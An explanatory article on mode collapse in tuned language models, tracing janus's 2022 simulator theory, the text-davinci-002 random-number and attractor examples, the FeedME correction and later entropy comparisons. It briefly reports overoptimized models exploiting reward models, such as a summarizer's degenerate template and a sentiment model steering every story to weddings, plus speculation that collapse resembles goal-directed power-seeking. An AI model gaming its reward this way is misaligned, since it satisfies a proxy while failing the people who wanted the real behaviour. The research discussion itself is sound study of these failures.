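# Mode collapse after preference training: the 2022 simulator-theory observation and later measurements

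## What is simulator theory, and what did it say about preference training?

Mode collapse is the concentration of a language model's outputs on a few answers or patterns when many others would be acceptable. For example, a model asked repeatedly for a random number may give mostly the same one. The term spread in this sense after Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), a post in which the pseudonymous researcher janus described narrow, overconfident answers from text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Two months earlier, janus had published *Simulators*, an essay on the nature of language models before tuning. Its ideas, now called simulator theory, describe a model that can continue text in an enormous range of voices. Whether the theory also predicted the narrow answers reported in November depends on what janus wrote in September.

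### Prediction and honest spread

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A base model has learned only this task, from a large body of text. At each position in that text, training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. To generate text by sampling, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Two samples from the same prompt often differ within a few words.

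Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and for ten equally likely outcomes it is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Temperature, T, is a setting applied during sampling. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, which sharpens the distribution when T is below 1 and flattens it when T is above 1. If a model gives the number 7 a probability of 70% and splits the other 30% equally among nine other numbers, 7 comes up 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 34% of the time at a temperature of 2. If all outcomes are equally likely, changing the temperature does not make any of them more likely.

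The penalty that training minimizes is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that the text really does continue with a number from one to ten, each equally often. A model that predicts all ten evenly pays −ln 0.1 every time, which is 2.30 nats. The model that favours 7 pays only 0.36 when the 7 turns up, but that happens one time in ten. The other nine times it pays 3.40. Its average cost is

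$$0.1 \times 0.36 + 0.9 \times 3.40 \approx 3.10 \text{ nats.}$$

The difference of about 0.79 nats is the extra loss from favouring one outcome without grounds. In general, if the true distribution is p and the prediction is q, the expected loss is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, which is zero only when the two distributions match. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities, including how uncertain the outcome is.

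Most scoring rules lack this property. If a rule gives one point for a correct guess and nothing for a miss, and the ten numbers are equally likely, someone who guesses evenly among them averages 0.1 points per round, and so does someone who always says "seven." If 7 comes up slightly more often than the rest, always saying "seven" becomes the best policy, and ever guessing another number lowers the average score.

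### What post-training changes

Post-training covers all training after the prediction stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction with log loss on example responses chosen by developers, so the model still learns the spread of its examples, whether wide or narrow. Preference training is post-training that uses judgements of which outputs are better. One form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The language model then generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities, and a larger penalty weight, β, keeps the model closer to them. Another form, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the preference pairs without a separate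 reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as reference. Fine-tuning on highly rated samples is also preference training, although it uses the same loss function as SFT.

### The September 2022 essay

*Simulators* is about the base model. *janus simulators*, a commentary published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates the essay to September 2022, just before ChatGPT, and warns that readers who know only ChatGPT will struggle to understand it.

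Earlier writers on AI risk had sorted possible AI systems into types. An agent pursues an objective, an oracle answers questions truthfully, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specific job. After long use of GPT-3 for open-ended text, janus thought that none of these types described it. GPT-3 could write out the plans of a goal-directed character and, a paragraph later, those of the character's enemy. It had never been trained to answer correctly, and it would continue a question with a false answer wherever that was the more likely text.

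janus proposed two terms, simulator and simulacrum. The simulator is the model, understood as a rule for continuing text, and a simulacrum is a character or process that appears in the text as the rule continues it. The analogy is with physics, whose laws apply everywhere and have no aims, although some things governed by them, such as animals, do. A student's failed exam is evidence about the student, not about the laws of physics. Similarly, janus argued, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is evidence about one simulacrum under one prompt, and a different prompt may do much better. As evidence, janus cited a 400% gain in GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists when the task was presented as Python code, and swings of up to 30% on benchmarks from reordering the examples in the prompt.

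In simulator theory, a prompt is partial evidence about where a text came from. A page or two of text doesn't settle who wrote it, where, or for what purpose, so a good predictor has to spread probability across the possibilities. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt gives an example in *Two problems with simulators as a frame*, an essay otherwise critical of janus's vocabulary. The prompt is the start of a news item, datelined New York, about John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 assigned about 90% probability to the satirical newspaper *The Onion* being the source. The model presumably didn't assign high probability to any particular *Onion* writer or date.

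A strong clue in the prompt can therefore justify narrow output from a base model. Narrow output is a flaw only when nothing in the prompt supports it, as with the 7 in the example above.

The essay's other main point is the contrast between prediction and reward. While GPT trains on text, each prediction is scored against a fixed next token, and nobody samples from the model and grades the consequences. Its predictions do not affect what text it gets, so it would gain nothing by steering towards passages that are easier to predict. janus wrote that predictive accuracy works by "judging actions directly, rather than their consequences". In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs determine what gets scored, and training pushes those outputs towards high scores. janus also pointed out that when the text so far does not settle the next token, log loss favours a spread of probabilities,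 whereas a system that maximizes expected utility has no comparable reason to become more random when it is uncertain.

The essay comes closest to describing mode collapse in an appendix on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. janus mentions a GAN for anime portraits that always posed its characters with their hands out of sight. Hands are hard to draw, and badly drawn ones make an image easy to identify as fake, so the generator can score well more easily by never showing them. janus explains that the generator can do this because it controls which images are judged, "like an RL policy", and the second network sees only single samples, never the whole distribution. Hands are common in real portraits, but their absence from all the generated ones cannot be detected from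 any single image.

### What janus wrote about RLHF

The essay says very little about tuned language models. It names InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, as an example of the genie type, and treats instruction following as one exploitable subset of the patterns that a text predictor learns. Its "Next steps" section, a list of topics for future posts, includes simulators modified by RLHF, rejection sampling and similar methods, and asks "how do we expect their behavior to diverge from the simulation objective?" The essay doesn't answer this question, which assumes some divergence but doesn't specify its direction.

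A careful reader might well still have inferred mode collapse from the essay. Log loss trains a base model to match the spread of outputs in its data, but a reward for single outputs doesn't depend on their spread. When that reward replaces log loss, training no longer pushes the model to keep ten equally good numbers equally likely. The anime GAN is a precedent for the mode collapse that follows.

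But the same reader could have argued the opposite. Other researchers had already shown that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a Bayesian interpretation. With β at 1, the ideal end point is the starting model conditioned on a criterion that the reward model estimates. On that reading, RLHF acts like adding a line to the prompt to say that raters liked the answer below. The result is still a simulator, focused on a smaller region of text, and it should keep whatever variety exists among answers that raters like. Raters have no reason to prefer one random number to another, so the tuned model should still produce all ten. The theory is therefore compatible with a tuned model that loses its spread and with one that keeps it. The outcome depends on β, the reward model and how long training runs, none of which the essay discusses.

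janus knew of the Bayesian result. A reader had commented under *Simulators* that RLHF seemed to rank oddly low among the planned topics, and janus replied that the subject was in fact a high priority, with a research project under way at Conjecture, the alignment company where janus then worked. The reply cites the result, calls it compatible with the simulator picture, and then gives reasons why practice departs from it. Laboratories set the penalty very low (janus gives 0.001 for one Anthropic paper, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times over), and they stop training long before it reaches anything like the optimum. Tuned models, janus added, do not behave like the original model conditioned on some natural criterion, since they "become often almost deterministic". In another reply in the same discussion janus used the term itself, writing that RLHF instruction tuning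 causes mode collapse, and suspected that a wider class of tuning methods has the same effect.

These replies evidently predate the November post, because janus still hoped to publish the project's findings "soon". But they describe behaviour janus had already seen in the tuned models, and janus applied the theory afterwards to explain why the Bayesian ideal had failed. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus likewise recounts noticing the behaviour and then trying out explanations for it. No dated forecast by janus from before these remarks has surfaced, although one could have gone unnoticed on janus's personal website or in chat rooms.

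janus does not seem to have claimed that *Simulators* predicted mode collapse. In a retrospective review in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus says the essay mostly contains "obvious and uncontroversial things" and was useful for pointing them out and supplying words for them. That seems about right for its bearing on mode collapse. The essay explains why a base model's variety is worth taking seriously, as a product of training and more than sampling noise, and so why its disappearance would need explaining, but it did not predict that the variety would disappear.

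### Does a language model really simulate anything?

The best-known objection to the essay came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where it appeared. He thought its core thesis was wrong and had watched people draw confident, mistaken conclusions from it. He took simulating a system to mean learning how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly until the desired time. He saw no reason to believe that GPT-4 handles text this way. He gave the example of a text that shows a cryptographic hash (a string that is easy to compute from some data but practically impossible to turn back into it) followed by the original data. The person who wrote the text had the data first, computed the hash, and pasted the two in the opposite order. Replaying that person's thoughts in the order of the text doesn't help get from the hash to the data. Habryka argued that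 much of what a model does to predict text must be ordinary problem-solving. He compared the model to an actor who works out a difficult scene using knowledge the character lacks and then fits the result to the role.

He had two bad inferences in mind. Some people had concluded that language models could never exceed human performance because they only simulate humans. Others had concluded that scaling them up would be safe because it would only produce a more faithful copy of the process behind the training data.

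Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong writer, replied that Habryka was attacking a claim the essay does not make. The text is what evolves in the simulation. The model supplies the rule by which one state of the text leads to the next, and sampling applies that rule repeatedly. This doesn't specify how the model computes the rule, and it doesn't require a miniature Earth or a miniature author inside the network. Habryka answered that in this sense almost any recurrent system is a simulator, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which looks ahead through a game one state at a time, so it is unclear what the word helps anyone predict.

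Steiner's answer, which bears directly on preference training, is that AlphaZero can't be given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue in Carlsen's style. Its training rewards high-scoring moves and tends to remove that kind of variation, whereas a model trained on predictive loss has to keep styles distinct to predict them. Steiner wrote this well after November 2022, so it can't count as foresight either, but it makes the essay's contrast between prediction and reward testable. An experimenter could give a model the opening of a text in a distinctive style and check whether the style persists.

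The dispute had narrowed considerably by the end. Another participant defended a rule of thumb for guessing what a base model will write, which is to work out which real-world process most probably produced the text so far and ask what that process would produce next. Habryka objected that current models know more than any human author, so no such process exists for much of what they write. The other participant replied that the rule was only a first approximation for base models and agreed that it fails for models after RLHF. Both rejected strong claims about the model's internals. janus has said that choosing between "predictors" and "simulators" misunderstands the theory, arguing that a predictor with a sampling loop is a simulator.

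I think Steiner's reading better fits the essay's text, which contains little about mechanism. But the sampling loop creates a difficulty that the slogan leaves out.

Greenblatt's second objection to the frame is that good prediction does not guarantee good generation. A model could give 1% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in real text, and behave arbitrarily once that token has appeared. On real text, this flaw adds about 0.01 nats per token to its loss (Greenblatt's post has 0.101, apparently a slip, since −ln 0.99 is 0.01005). But a 1,000-token sample from the model has a 99.996% chance of containing the token, and the model's low loss on real text does not constrain what it writes after that.

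Greenblatt suspected, with less confidence, that something like this happens in practice, with base models sampled at a temperature of 1 often falling into repetitive loops that are very rare in human writing. If so, a base model's samples imperfectly reflect even the text it trained on, and a researcher who uses them as the baseline for measuring lost variety has to check them for loops.

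## What did the November 2022 post report?

The Conjecture post mostly compares two OpenAI models side by side, the GPT-3 base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. janus gave both the same prompt, sampled several completions, usually at a temperature of 1, and coloured each token by the probability the model had given it. janus called the post an "infodump" and moved two planned sections, on hypotheses and proposed experiments, into another draft.

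janus picked the prompts by hand, many of them because something odd had already happened, and gave no counts over a wider sample. The comparisons can therefore show that a behaviour exists, but they can't show how common it is. The post also originally blamed RLHF, which OpenAI had not used on text-davinci-002, as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains. And davinci may be the wrong baseline. In a footnote to the Conjecture post, janus wrote that text-davinci-002 more likely started from code-davinci-002, although the random-number predictions of that model were typically very similar to davinci's.

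### "Are bugs real?"

When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it gave nearly the same paragraph in sample after sample, saying that the question has no single answer. The model often assigned the tokens in this reply probabilities above 99%. At exactly 99% per token, a run of thirty tokens would come out the same about 74% of the time. davinci's completions of the same prompt varied far more. text-davinci-002 also answered many similar questions, such as "Are AIs real?", with almost exactly the same template.

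A commenter who looked up the probabilities for the bare question found a less extreme distribution. After an opening line break, text-davinci-002 assigned 38% to "Yes", 36% to "There" (usually the start of "There is no simple answer") and 12% to the first letter of "Bugs are real." So the answer was plainly that bugs are real in about half of the samples at a temperature of 1, and in all of them at 0. Another commenter got the same figures and said the post had given the impression that the evasive reply's probability was nearer 90%. Adding a request to answer clearly and concisely raised the share of straight answers above 95%.

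These figures weaken the joke about a model that won't admit bugs exist, but most of the observation still holds. The model had two or three stock replies, and little varied after the first word determined which one it gave.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued in the comments that this often isn't a fault for such a question. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, its developers want it to answer "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in the rest. He added that text-davinci-002 probably wasn't good enough to do this and would just answer "Yes" every time. He also listed uses for which people do want variety, such as choosing a favourite from several completions or taking a majority vote over several attempts at a problem.

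### The lawyer who keeps leaving

janus's first explanation for the bugs reply was overfitting. OpenAI's tuning data presumably contained inclusive, noncommittal answers to controversial questions, and "are bugs real" looked enough like one of those questions to set off the same response. A story made janus doubt this.

The story was a greentext, a format from the forum 4chan in which a narrator called "anon" tells an anecdote in short lines. Earlier in 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had claimed that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was sentient. In janus's prompt, anon was the lawyer LaMDA had hired through Lemoine. text-davinci-002 continued the prompt in almost the same way every time, with anon leaving and the story ending soon after it began. janus then restarted generation from a slightly later point and got essentially the same continuations. They differed mainly in the Google employee's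 reaction to the news, which was usually "disappointed" or "relieved" and in one sample "crestfallen".

OpenAI's tuning data is unlikely to have contained many greentexts about chatbots looking for a lawyer, let alone ones that end in anticlimax. janus concluded that the narrowing had spread well beyond the kind of text OpenAI had tuned the model on. This matters more to the wider question about mode collapse than the bugs reply does, because a few repetitive training examples could explain that reply.

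One commenter pointed out a weakness in the story as evidence, which is that some of the repeated steps followed naturally from what anon had just said. For example, once anon admits to joking, Lemoine being sad is about the only reasonable next line. Another commenter got decent greentexts at a temperature of 1 by asking for a long one.

### Random integers and a loaded die

Random numbers avoid most of these complications, because nobody has a reason to prefer one number over another. janus used a prompt in which a questioner asks for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the reply begins "Ok, the integer is". Ian McKenzie, who worked with janus on a related project, plotted the probability each model assigned to every number. davinci's distribution was fairly flat, with a small peak at 42. text-davinci-002's distribution had a much larger peak at 97.

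Small changes in wording usually didn't change the top choice but reordered the numbers below it. A completely different prompt often produced a different top choice, usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. An even choice among 101 integers would give each one about 1%. When the prompt stressed that the number should be random, both models' distributions became flatter.

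Scott Alexander had already published a version of this result in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022). With the prompt shown there, the older model gave varied answers, while the newer one mostly answered 63 and otherwise usually 66. The newer model assigned 63 a probability of 36%, but Alexander noted that it came up more often than that. He ran both models at the same temperature but didn't give its value. A temperature below 1 would make 63 appear more often than its 36% probability. If so, the sampling temperature explains some of the impression that the model "almost always" picks 63, but the 36% comes from the model.

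janus saw a possible excuse for text-davinci-002. People are poor random number generators, and a prompt in which someone names a number might call for a prediction of human habits. So janus also wrote prompts in which a fair die produces the number and the speaker only reports it. A good predictor should then spread its probability evenly over the faces. text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number instead. A commenter who reran the test with a six-sided die found that the model gave the 6 a probability above 73%, where a fair die would give it about 17%. Of all the results in the post, this one is the hardest to defend as good prediction, because the prompt itself states what the distribution should be.

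### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore variety

Some people who heard about these results suggested that tuning had just lowered the model's effective temperature. If so, a user could undo the effect by turning the temperature up. janus tried this on the bugs question. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers hardly changed. At 1.9, they quickly broke down into nonsense, but they still followed the template of saying there is no universal answer until the first nonsense token.

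A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model gives 99% to one answer and 0.9% to a second, equally sensible one, and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 1,000 nonsense tokens, so that each of these has a probability of one in a million. At a temperature of 2 the sampler takes the square root of every probability and rescales. The square roots are

$$\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995, \qquad \sqrt{0.009} \approx 0.095, \qquad 1000 \times \sqrt{0.000001} = 1.$$

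They add up to about 2.09, and dividing each by that total gives the last row of the table. The other rows use the same rule.

| Temperature | First answer | Second sensible answer | All nonsense tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 92% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 1.9 | 56% | 4.7% | 39% |
| 2 | 48% | 4.5% | 48% |

Raising the temperature increases the probability of unlikely tokens by the largest factor, and the least likely tokens are nonsense. Going from a temperature of 1 to 2 makes the second answer five times as likely and each nonsense token nearly 480 times as likely. At any temperature, the second answer's probability is at most about 4.8%. If every token were sampled from this distribution at a temperature of 1.9, fewer than 1% of ten-token stretches would be free of nonsense.

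The random-number results give a second argument, which doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options from most to least likely. But text-davinci-002's ranking of the integers seemed uncorrelated with davinci's or code-davinci-002's, apart from a shared bias toward 42 on some prompts, so no temperature setting could turn either model's ranking into text-davinci-002's.

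This also counts against a simpler account that Christiano offered in the comments. He suspected that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to stick to the answers it would give at a temperature of 0, since those are most likely to be correct or reasonable. The effect would resemble lowering the temperature, which is the same as scaling up all the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. He acknowledged that tuning does something slightly more sophisticated, because the tuned model avoids some of the problems that base models have at a temperature of 0. His account may well explain much of what happens in ordinary prose, but it doesn't explain how 97 overtook 42.

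janus considered a more targeted repair as well, which was to remove any extremely likely token and rescale the rest. The highest-ranked alternatives usually did look reasonable, even where their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero, so the information about them hadn't vanished. But some tokens ought to be nearly certain, such as the second half of a word that the model has already begun. A program that applied the repair would have to know which certainties were justified, and for that it would need some understanding of the text.

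### Attractors

janus was more struck by what happened over whole passages than by the temperature tests, which covered one token at a time. To describe it, janus borrowed the term "attractor" from the study of dynamical systems, where it means a state that a system reaches from many different starting points. In generated text, an attractor is an ending or pattern that comes back after someone has changed the earlier words.

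To demonstrate one, janus took text-davinci-002's reply to a variant of the bugs question at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the most likely token. The reply ended by leaving it to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus changed one word in the opening sentence and let the model continue from there. The next few words adapted to the change, but the reply ended with almost the same sentence as the original. janus then made a bigger change, so that the second sentence attributed belief in bugs to people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The final sentence matched the original word for word.

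janus tried several more edits before one of them produced a different ending, in which bugs are probably real. Even there, the model stayed highly confident in each token. In general, janus reported, the text departed from the template for as long as it needed to make sense of the edit and then returned.

janus had found no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. That needs a qualification, because base models do fall into repetitive loops, as Greenblatt suspected. Alexander calls this a common failure of GPT-3, and janus mentions the bias too. The difference is that such a loop repeats whatever happened to come before it, whereas text-davinci-002 came back to particular content that the altered text had not supplied.

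A commenter pointed to another likely case, which Megan Kinniment had described that June. When asked to write in Morse code, text-davinci-002 drifted towards the phrase "I caught the fish". For the prompt "spectrality", it wrote Morse code for "S CAUGHT THE FISH". Because Kinniment's example comes from a different person and task, the attractors are less likely to have been a peculiarity of janus's prompts.

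### Two overoptimized models

janus added two older cases in which developers had trained a model too hard against a reward model. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and past some point the language model raises its score by exploiting the approximation's errors. Researchers call this overoptimization.

One case is in an appendix to OpenAI's paper *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. OpenAI had trained a summarizer against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of summaries. After too much of this training, its summaries of posts from an advice forum all followed one peculiar template, with recurring errors such as "postponees" and the invented word "thoghtwise". One includes a plea for a change of policy "at work now pls halp". janus was nonetheless impressed by how much of a post the template could compress.

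The other case is an anecdote that janus heard from Christiano. While Christiano was at OpenAI, he and his colleagues accidentally overoptimized a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment. The model's text ended up describing a wedding party whatever prompt they gave it. Usually the story led to the wedding plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano told janus that they had tested only prompts from a fiction dataset, and that as far as he knew OpenAI had not looked into the behaviour further.

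In these two cases the developers did optimize against a learned reward, so the cases, unlike text-davinci-002, support a link between reward training and collapse. But both come from training that had gone wrong, and one is known only from an account retold from memory. They provide little evidence about a model that developers trained moderately and considered fit for release.

janus drew a larger hypothesis from the weddings. text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, while the sentiment model had one for everything. Perhaps, janus suggested, a model first acquires many separate attractors, which merge into one as optimization continues. Christiano offered a plainer explanation in the comments. text-davinci-002's training rewarded it for doing what the user asked, so different prompts called for different replies. A sentiment score rewards a wedding however the story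 begins. On his account the two models differ because their rewards differ, and nothing needs to merge.

### Prompts that avoid the collapse

Some prompts produced varied text from text-davinci-002, although still with more high-probability tokens than was typical of davinci. Collapse was very likely when the prompt resembled the tuning data, as questions and instructions do. It was also common when the model could plausibly continue by copying earlier text. For instance, when a prompt contained a summary, text-davinci-002 tended to repeat it almost verbatim, while davinci did not. Neither pattern explains the greentext, because it was unlike the tuning data and its ending copied nothing from the prompt.

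janus found one way to get fairly even random numbers from text-davinci-002. The prompt looked like a session with a Python interpreter, a program that runs code and prints the result, and the model had to supply the output of a command for a random integer. In this format text-davinci-002's distribution was flatter than davinci's, though not as flat as code-davinci-002's. When janus put the same code inside a chat, the effect was much weaker. So the tuned model could still produce an even spread of numbers, and whether it did depended on what kind of text it appeared to be continuing.

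Putting worked examples in the prompt was another way to escape mode collapse. Riley Goodside had posted GPT-3's attempts to describe the shapes of letters, which were so bad that the model seemed not to know what letters look like. janus noticed that the descriptions kept rearranging the same few parts, such as rectangles and curved lines, and guessed that they came from text-davinci-002. janus then wrote a prompt with several sample descriptions, each taking a different approach and mentioning only parts the letter has. With these examples, the model's descriptions resembled the letters fairly well. Anyone who had tested only the plain question would have mistaken a collapsed style of answering for missing knowledge.

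### A simulator, or something more like an agent?

janus thought that text-davinci-002 no longer spread its probability over the possible sources of a text, as simulator theory expects of a base model. It gave almost no probability to most continuations that were consistent with the prompt, including ones that were accurate and harmless and so fitted OpenAI's own aims for the model, and it put nearly everything on one specific outcome. On prompts that caused collapse, janus wrote, its behaviour resembled "a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator". The next sentence of the Conjecture post admits that janus did not yet know what this resemblance meant.

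janus developed the idea furthest for the wedding parties. A section break frees the writer from everything earlier in the story, so it leaves more options open, and janus compared this to the tendency of agents with many different goals to seek power. Some predictions followed. The model should break off a story more often when no short, natural route to a wedding exists, and further optimization should make this more frequent. janus reported no tests of either prediction.

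Several readers thought the evidence did not establish agency. One observed that in the replies about bugs, the middle sentence always contrasted with the first and never affected the last. An agent with a fixed conclusion would be expected to build a case for it, and the commenter said that examples of this would be much stronger evidence. The wedding stories might have been such examples if anyone had been able to reproduce them. The same commenter doubted the comparison with power-seeking, because a model rewarded for a single piece of text gains nothing from keeping options open after that text ends.

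This objection also limits what the attractor experiment can establish. The final sentence returned after janus's edits, which could mean that the model was steering towards a goal, or that it had learned a closing line that depends very little on the sentences before it. An experimenter could test this by making edits that contradict the usual ending and checking whether the model writes extra text to justify returning to it or just states it anyway. janus's results slightly suggest steering, since the text accommodated each change before the ending returned, but a handful of examples about bugs can't settle the question.

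The commenter Jozdien argued that text-davinci-002 was still a simulator, but that tuning had changed its assumptions about the world it was describing. A base model trained on text from a world where people constantly hedge and rarely quarrel would also hedge, and it would steer awkward conversations back to politeness because conversations in that world go that way. On this view, even the break before a wedding story could be a quick way back to a more familiar kind of text. Jozdien thought the strange random numbers could be a side effect of greater certainty about which world the text described, but called them the hardest part to explain and conceded that the account might explain too much.

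That concession seems fair, because any output would fit some sufficiently odd imaginary world, such as one where a die usually lands on six. janus's comparison with an agent is at least as loose, since the post names no goal that text-davinci-002 was pursuing when it picked 97. The post's more lasting contribution was probably the term "mode collapse". A later review on its page credits it above all with popularizing the phrase for language models, and describes the rest as "just a case study". By March 2023 other researchers had begun to measure the effect. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* treated it as a large rise in a model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its outputs.

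## Was RLHF the cause of the 2022 examples?

janus first published *Mysteries of mode collapse* under a longer title, "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", and dropped the last three words within two weeks. Several people whom janus considered credible had said that OpenAI never used RLHF on text-davinci-002. janus announced the mistake in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and put a notice at the top of the original post, but left the body as it was. Readers were to substitute "mystery method" wherever it gave RLHF as text-davinci-002's training.

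The observations hold regardless of the training method, but janus's explanation of them was in doubt. janus had suspected reinforcement learning partly because text-davinci-002 was confident without grounds, and log loss penalizes that kind of confidence.

### FeedME

The mystery method did use log loss. OpenAI named it FeedME in its model index for researchers, a web page that has since been taken down but is archived. FeedME is SFT on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that human labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI used it for text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models. It counts as preference training, but it has no reward model, and the model being tuned learns from a fixed set of texts instead of generating new ones for scoring.

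If a model produces response y with probability p(y), and labellers give y top marks with probability r(y), then y's share of the kept samples is proportional to p(y) × r(y). Suppose the samples are random integers from 0 to 100, all equally likely. If labellers give every integer top marks equally often, filtering doesn't change the distribution. If they give 97 top marks twice as often as any other integer, its share rises from about 1% to about 2%. Its share would pass 50% after seven rounds, with each new round using samples from a model trained on the samples kept from the previous round.

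It therefore matters which models wrote the samples. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said they came from a "mix of previously trained models" and that probably very few, if any, came from base models. A participant in the discussion under janus's correction pointed out that if an RLHF model with the same stock answers had written the samples, RLHF would have shaped the behaviour and FeedME would only have copied it. But Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, which might have been RLHF models, earlier FeedME models, or models tuned only on human demonstrations.

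The narrowing could also have arisen without RLHF. Log loss does little to preserve variety on prompts unlike the training examples, or when training repeats a small set of examples many times. A model that overfits puts too much probability on the responses it has seen. In a comment under *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, the author recalls OpenAI reporting that overfitting improved InstructGPT's human ratings, which would give a developer a reason to allow it. OpenAI has not published enough about text-davinci-002 to show whether this happened.

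### How the mistake spread

In January 2022, OpenAI announced that it had trained its InstructGPT models with RLHF and that these were now the default models on its API. In a side note, which janus found only on the day of the correction, OpenAI added that the API versions were updated models trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method, which it would describe in a later publication. Anyone who missed the note would naturally have assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model.

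janus could not remember how the assumption had hardened into fact. For months janus had told dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and may have taken it as confirmation when people who seemed likely to know didn't object. The behaviour itself also seemed to fit, since reinforcement learning was known to reduce entropy. That made the reasoning circular: the narrow outputs suggested that OpenAI had used RLHF, and RLHF then explained the narrow outputs. janus apologized for having helped to spread the error.

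LessWrong users were still disputing whether OpenAI had misled people in February 2025, in a discussion titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*. One participant said OpenAI had definitely lied. Another thought it had not explicitly lied, but agreed that its documentation was easy to misread and that the organization had done little to clear up the confusion, although individual researchers had. The accuser then asked for one example of someone who had read the documentation correctly before the model index came out, and was less sure about OpenAI's conduct afterwards.

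### A comparison with an RLHF model

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 after both of janus's posts. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* cites the model index to explain how its training differed. OpenAI had trained it against a reward model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so it was an RLHF model in the strict sense. Researchers could now give the same prompts to a base model, a FeedME model and an RLHF model.

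| Model | Training |
| --- | --- |
| davinci | Next-token prediction only |
| code-davinci-002 | Next-token prediction only, with more training than davinci |
| text-davinci-002 | Started from code-davinci-002, then FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | Started from code-davinci-002, then RLHF, with SFT beforehand |

The March 2023 Conjecture post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compares the last three of these models. It first repeats janus's request for a random integer between 0 and 100. text-davinci-002 again favoured 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. In a second prompt from janus's post, an AI assistant thinks of an integer and tells the user what it is. The post concludes that FeedME seems to have narrowed text-davinci-002's answers to this prompt too.

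On a third prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models. The author later called this result weaker than hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer that prompt with a number. Its high entropy on that prompt is therefore weak evidence of how evenly it chooses between numbers.

Two more prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, each about to print a random number. Across these and janus's two prompts, the author found that the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones. But text-davinci-002 had already avoided collapse on janus's own Python prompt, so half of the comparison used a format in which little collapse was likely. The author deliberately chose formats unlike ordinary requests and invited readers to find collapse in them. Early attempts to rewrite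 the two prompts as questions and answers did not produce collapse either.

The entropy figures are also imprecise, because OpenAI's API didn't return the probability of every token. The author therefore plotted how high each entropy could be if the remaining probability were spread evenly over all tokens other than the numbers. An unaccounted-for 5% of the probability adds 0.15 nats if a single token holds all of it and 0.69 nats if 50,000 tokens share it equally. For comparison, an even choice among 101 integers has an entropy of 4.62 nats.

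### The base model and the greentext

The Conjecture author also returned to the story in which the lawyer keeps leaving, cutting the prompt off before any mention of leaving and sampling ten completions from davinci. In six, the lawyer left within five lines. Three got stuck repeating lines about being "a slave to the status quo" indefinitely, and one did neither. The untuned model evidently also often produced the ending that had persuaded janus that tuning causes collapse far from the tuning data.

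The six out of ten result weakens janus's example, but less than it first appears to. The test used a temperature of 0.3, whereas janus usually used 1. At 0.3, a token that is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1 becomes about ten times as likely. A low temperature also encourages repetitive loops. The completions show that leaving is a natural way for the story to go, but not that davinci would keep writing it that way at a temperature of 1, which was the contrast janus had drawn. The test also used davinci, which is not the model OpenAI started from when it made text-davinci-002.

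### How much the author claimed

The author described the conclusion as "confident but not certain" and noted that nobody can test every prompt. As the word "differentially" in the title indicates, the claim is only that RLHF had not been shown to cause more collapse than other fine-tuning, so both may cause some. The author later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report had since shown an RLHF model with lower entropy and worse calibration than its base model, and acknowledged that overoptimized models also have low entropy.

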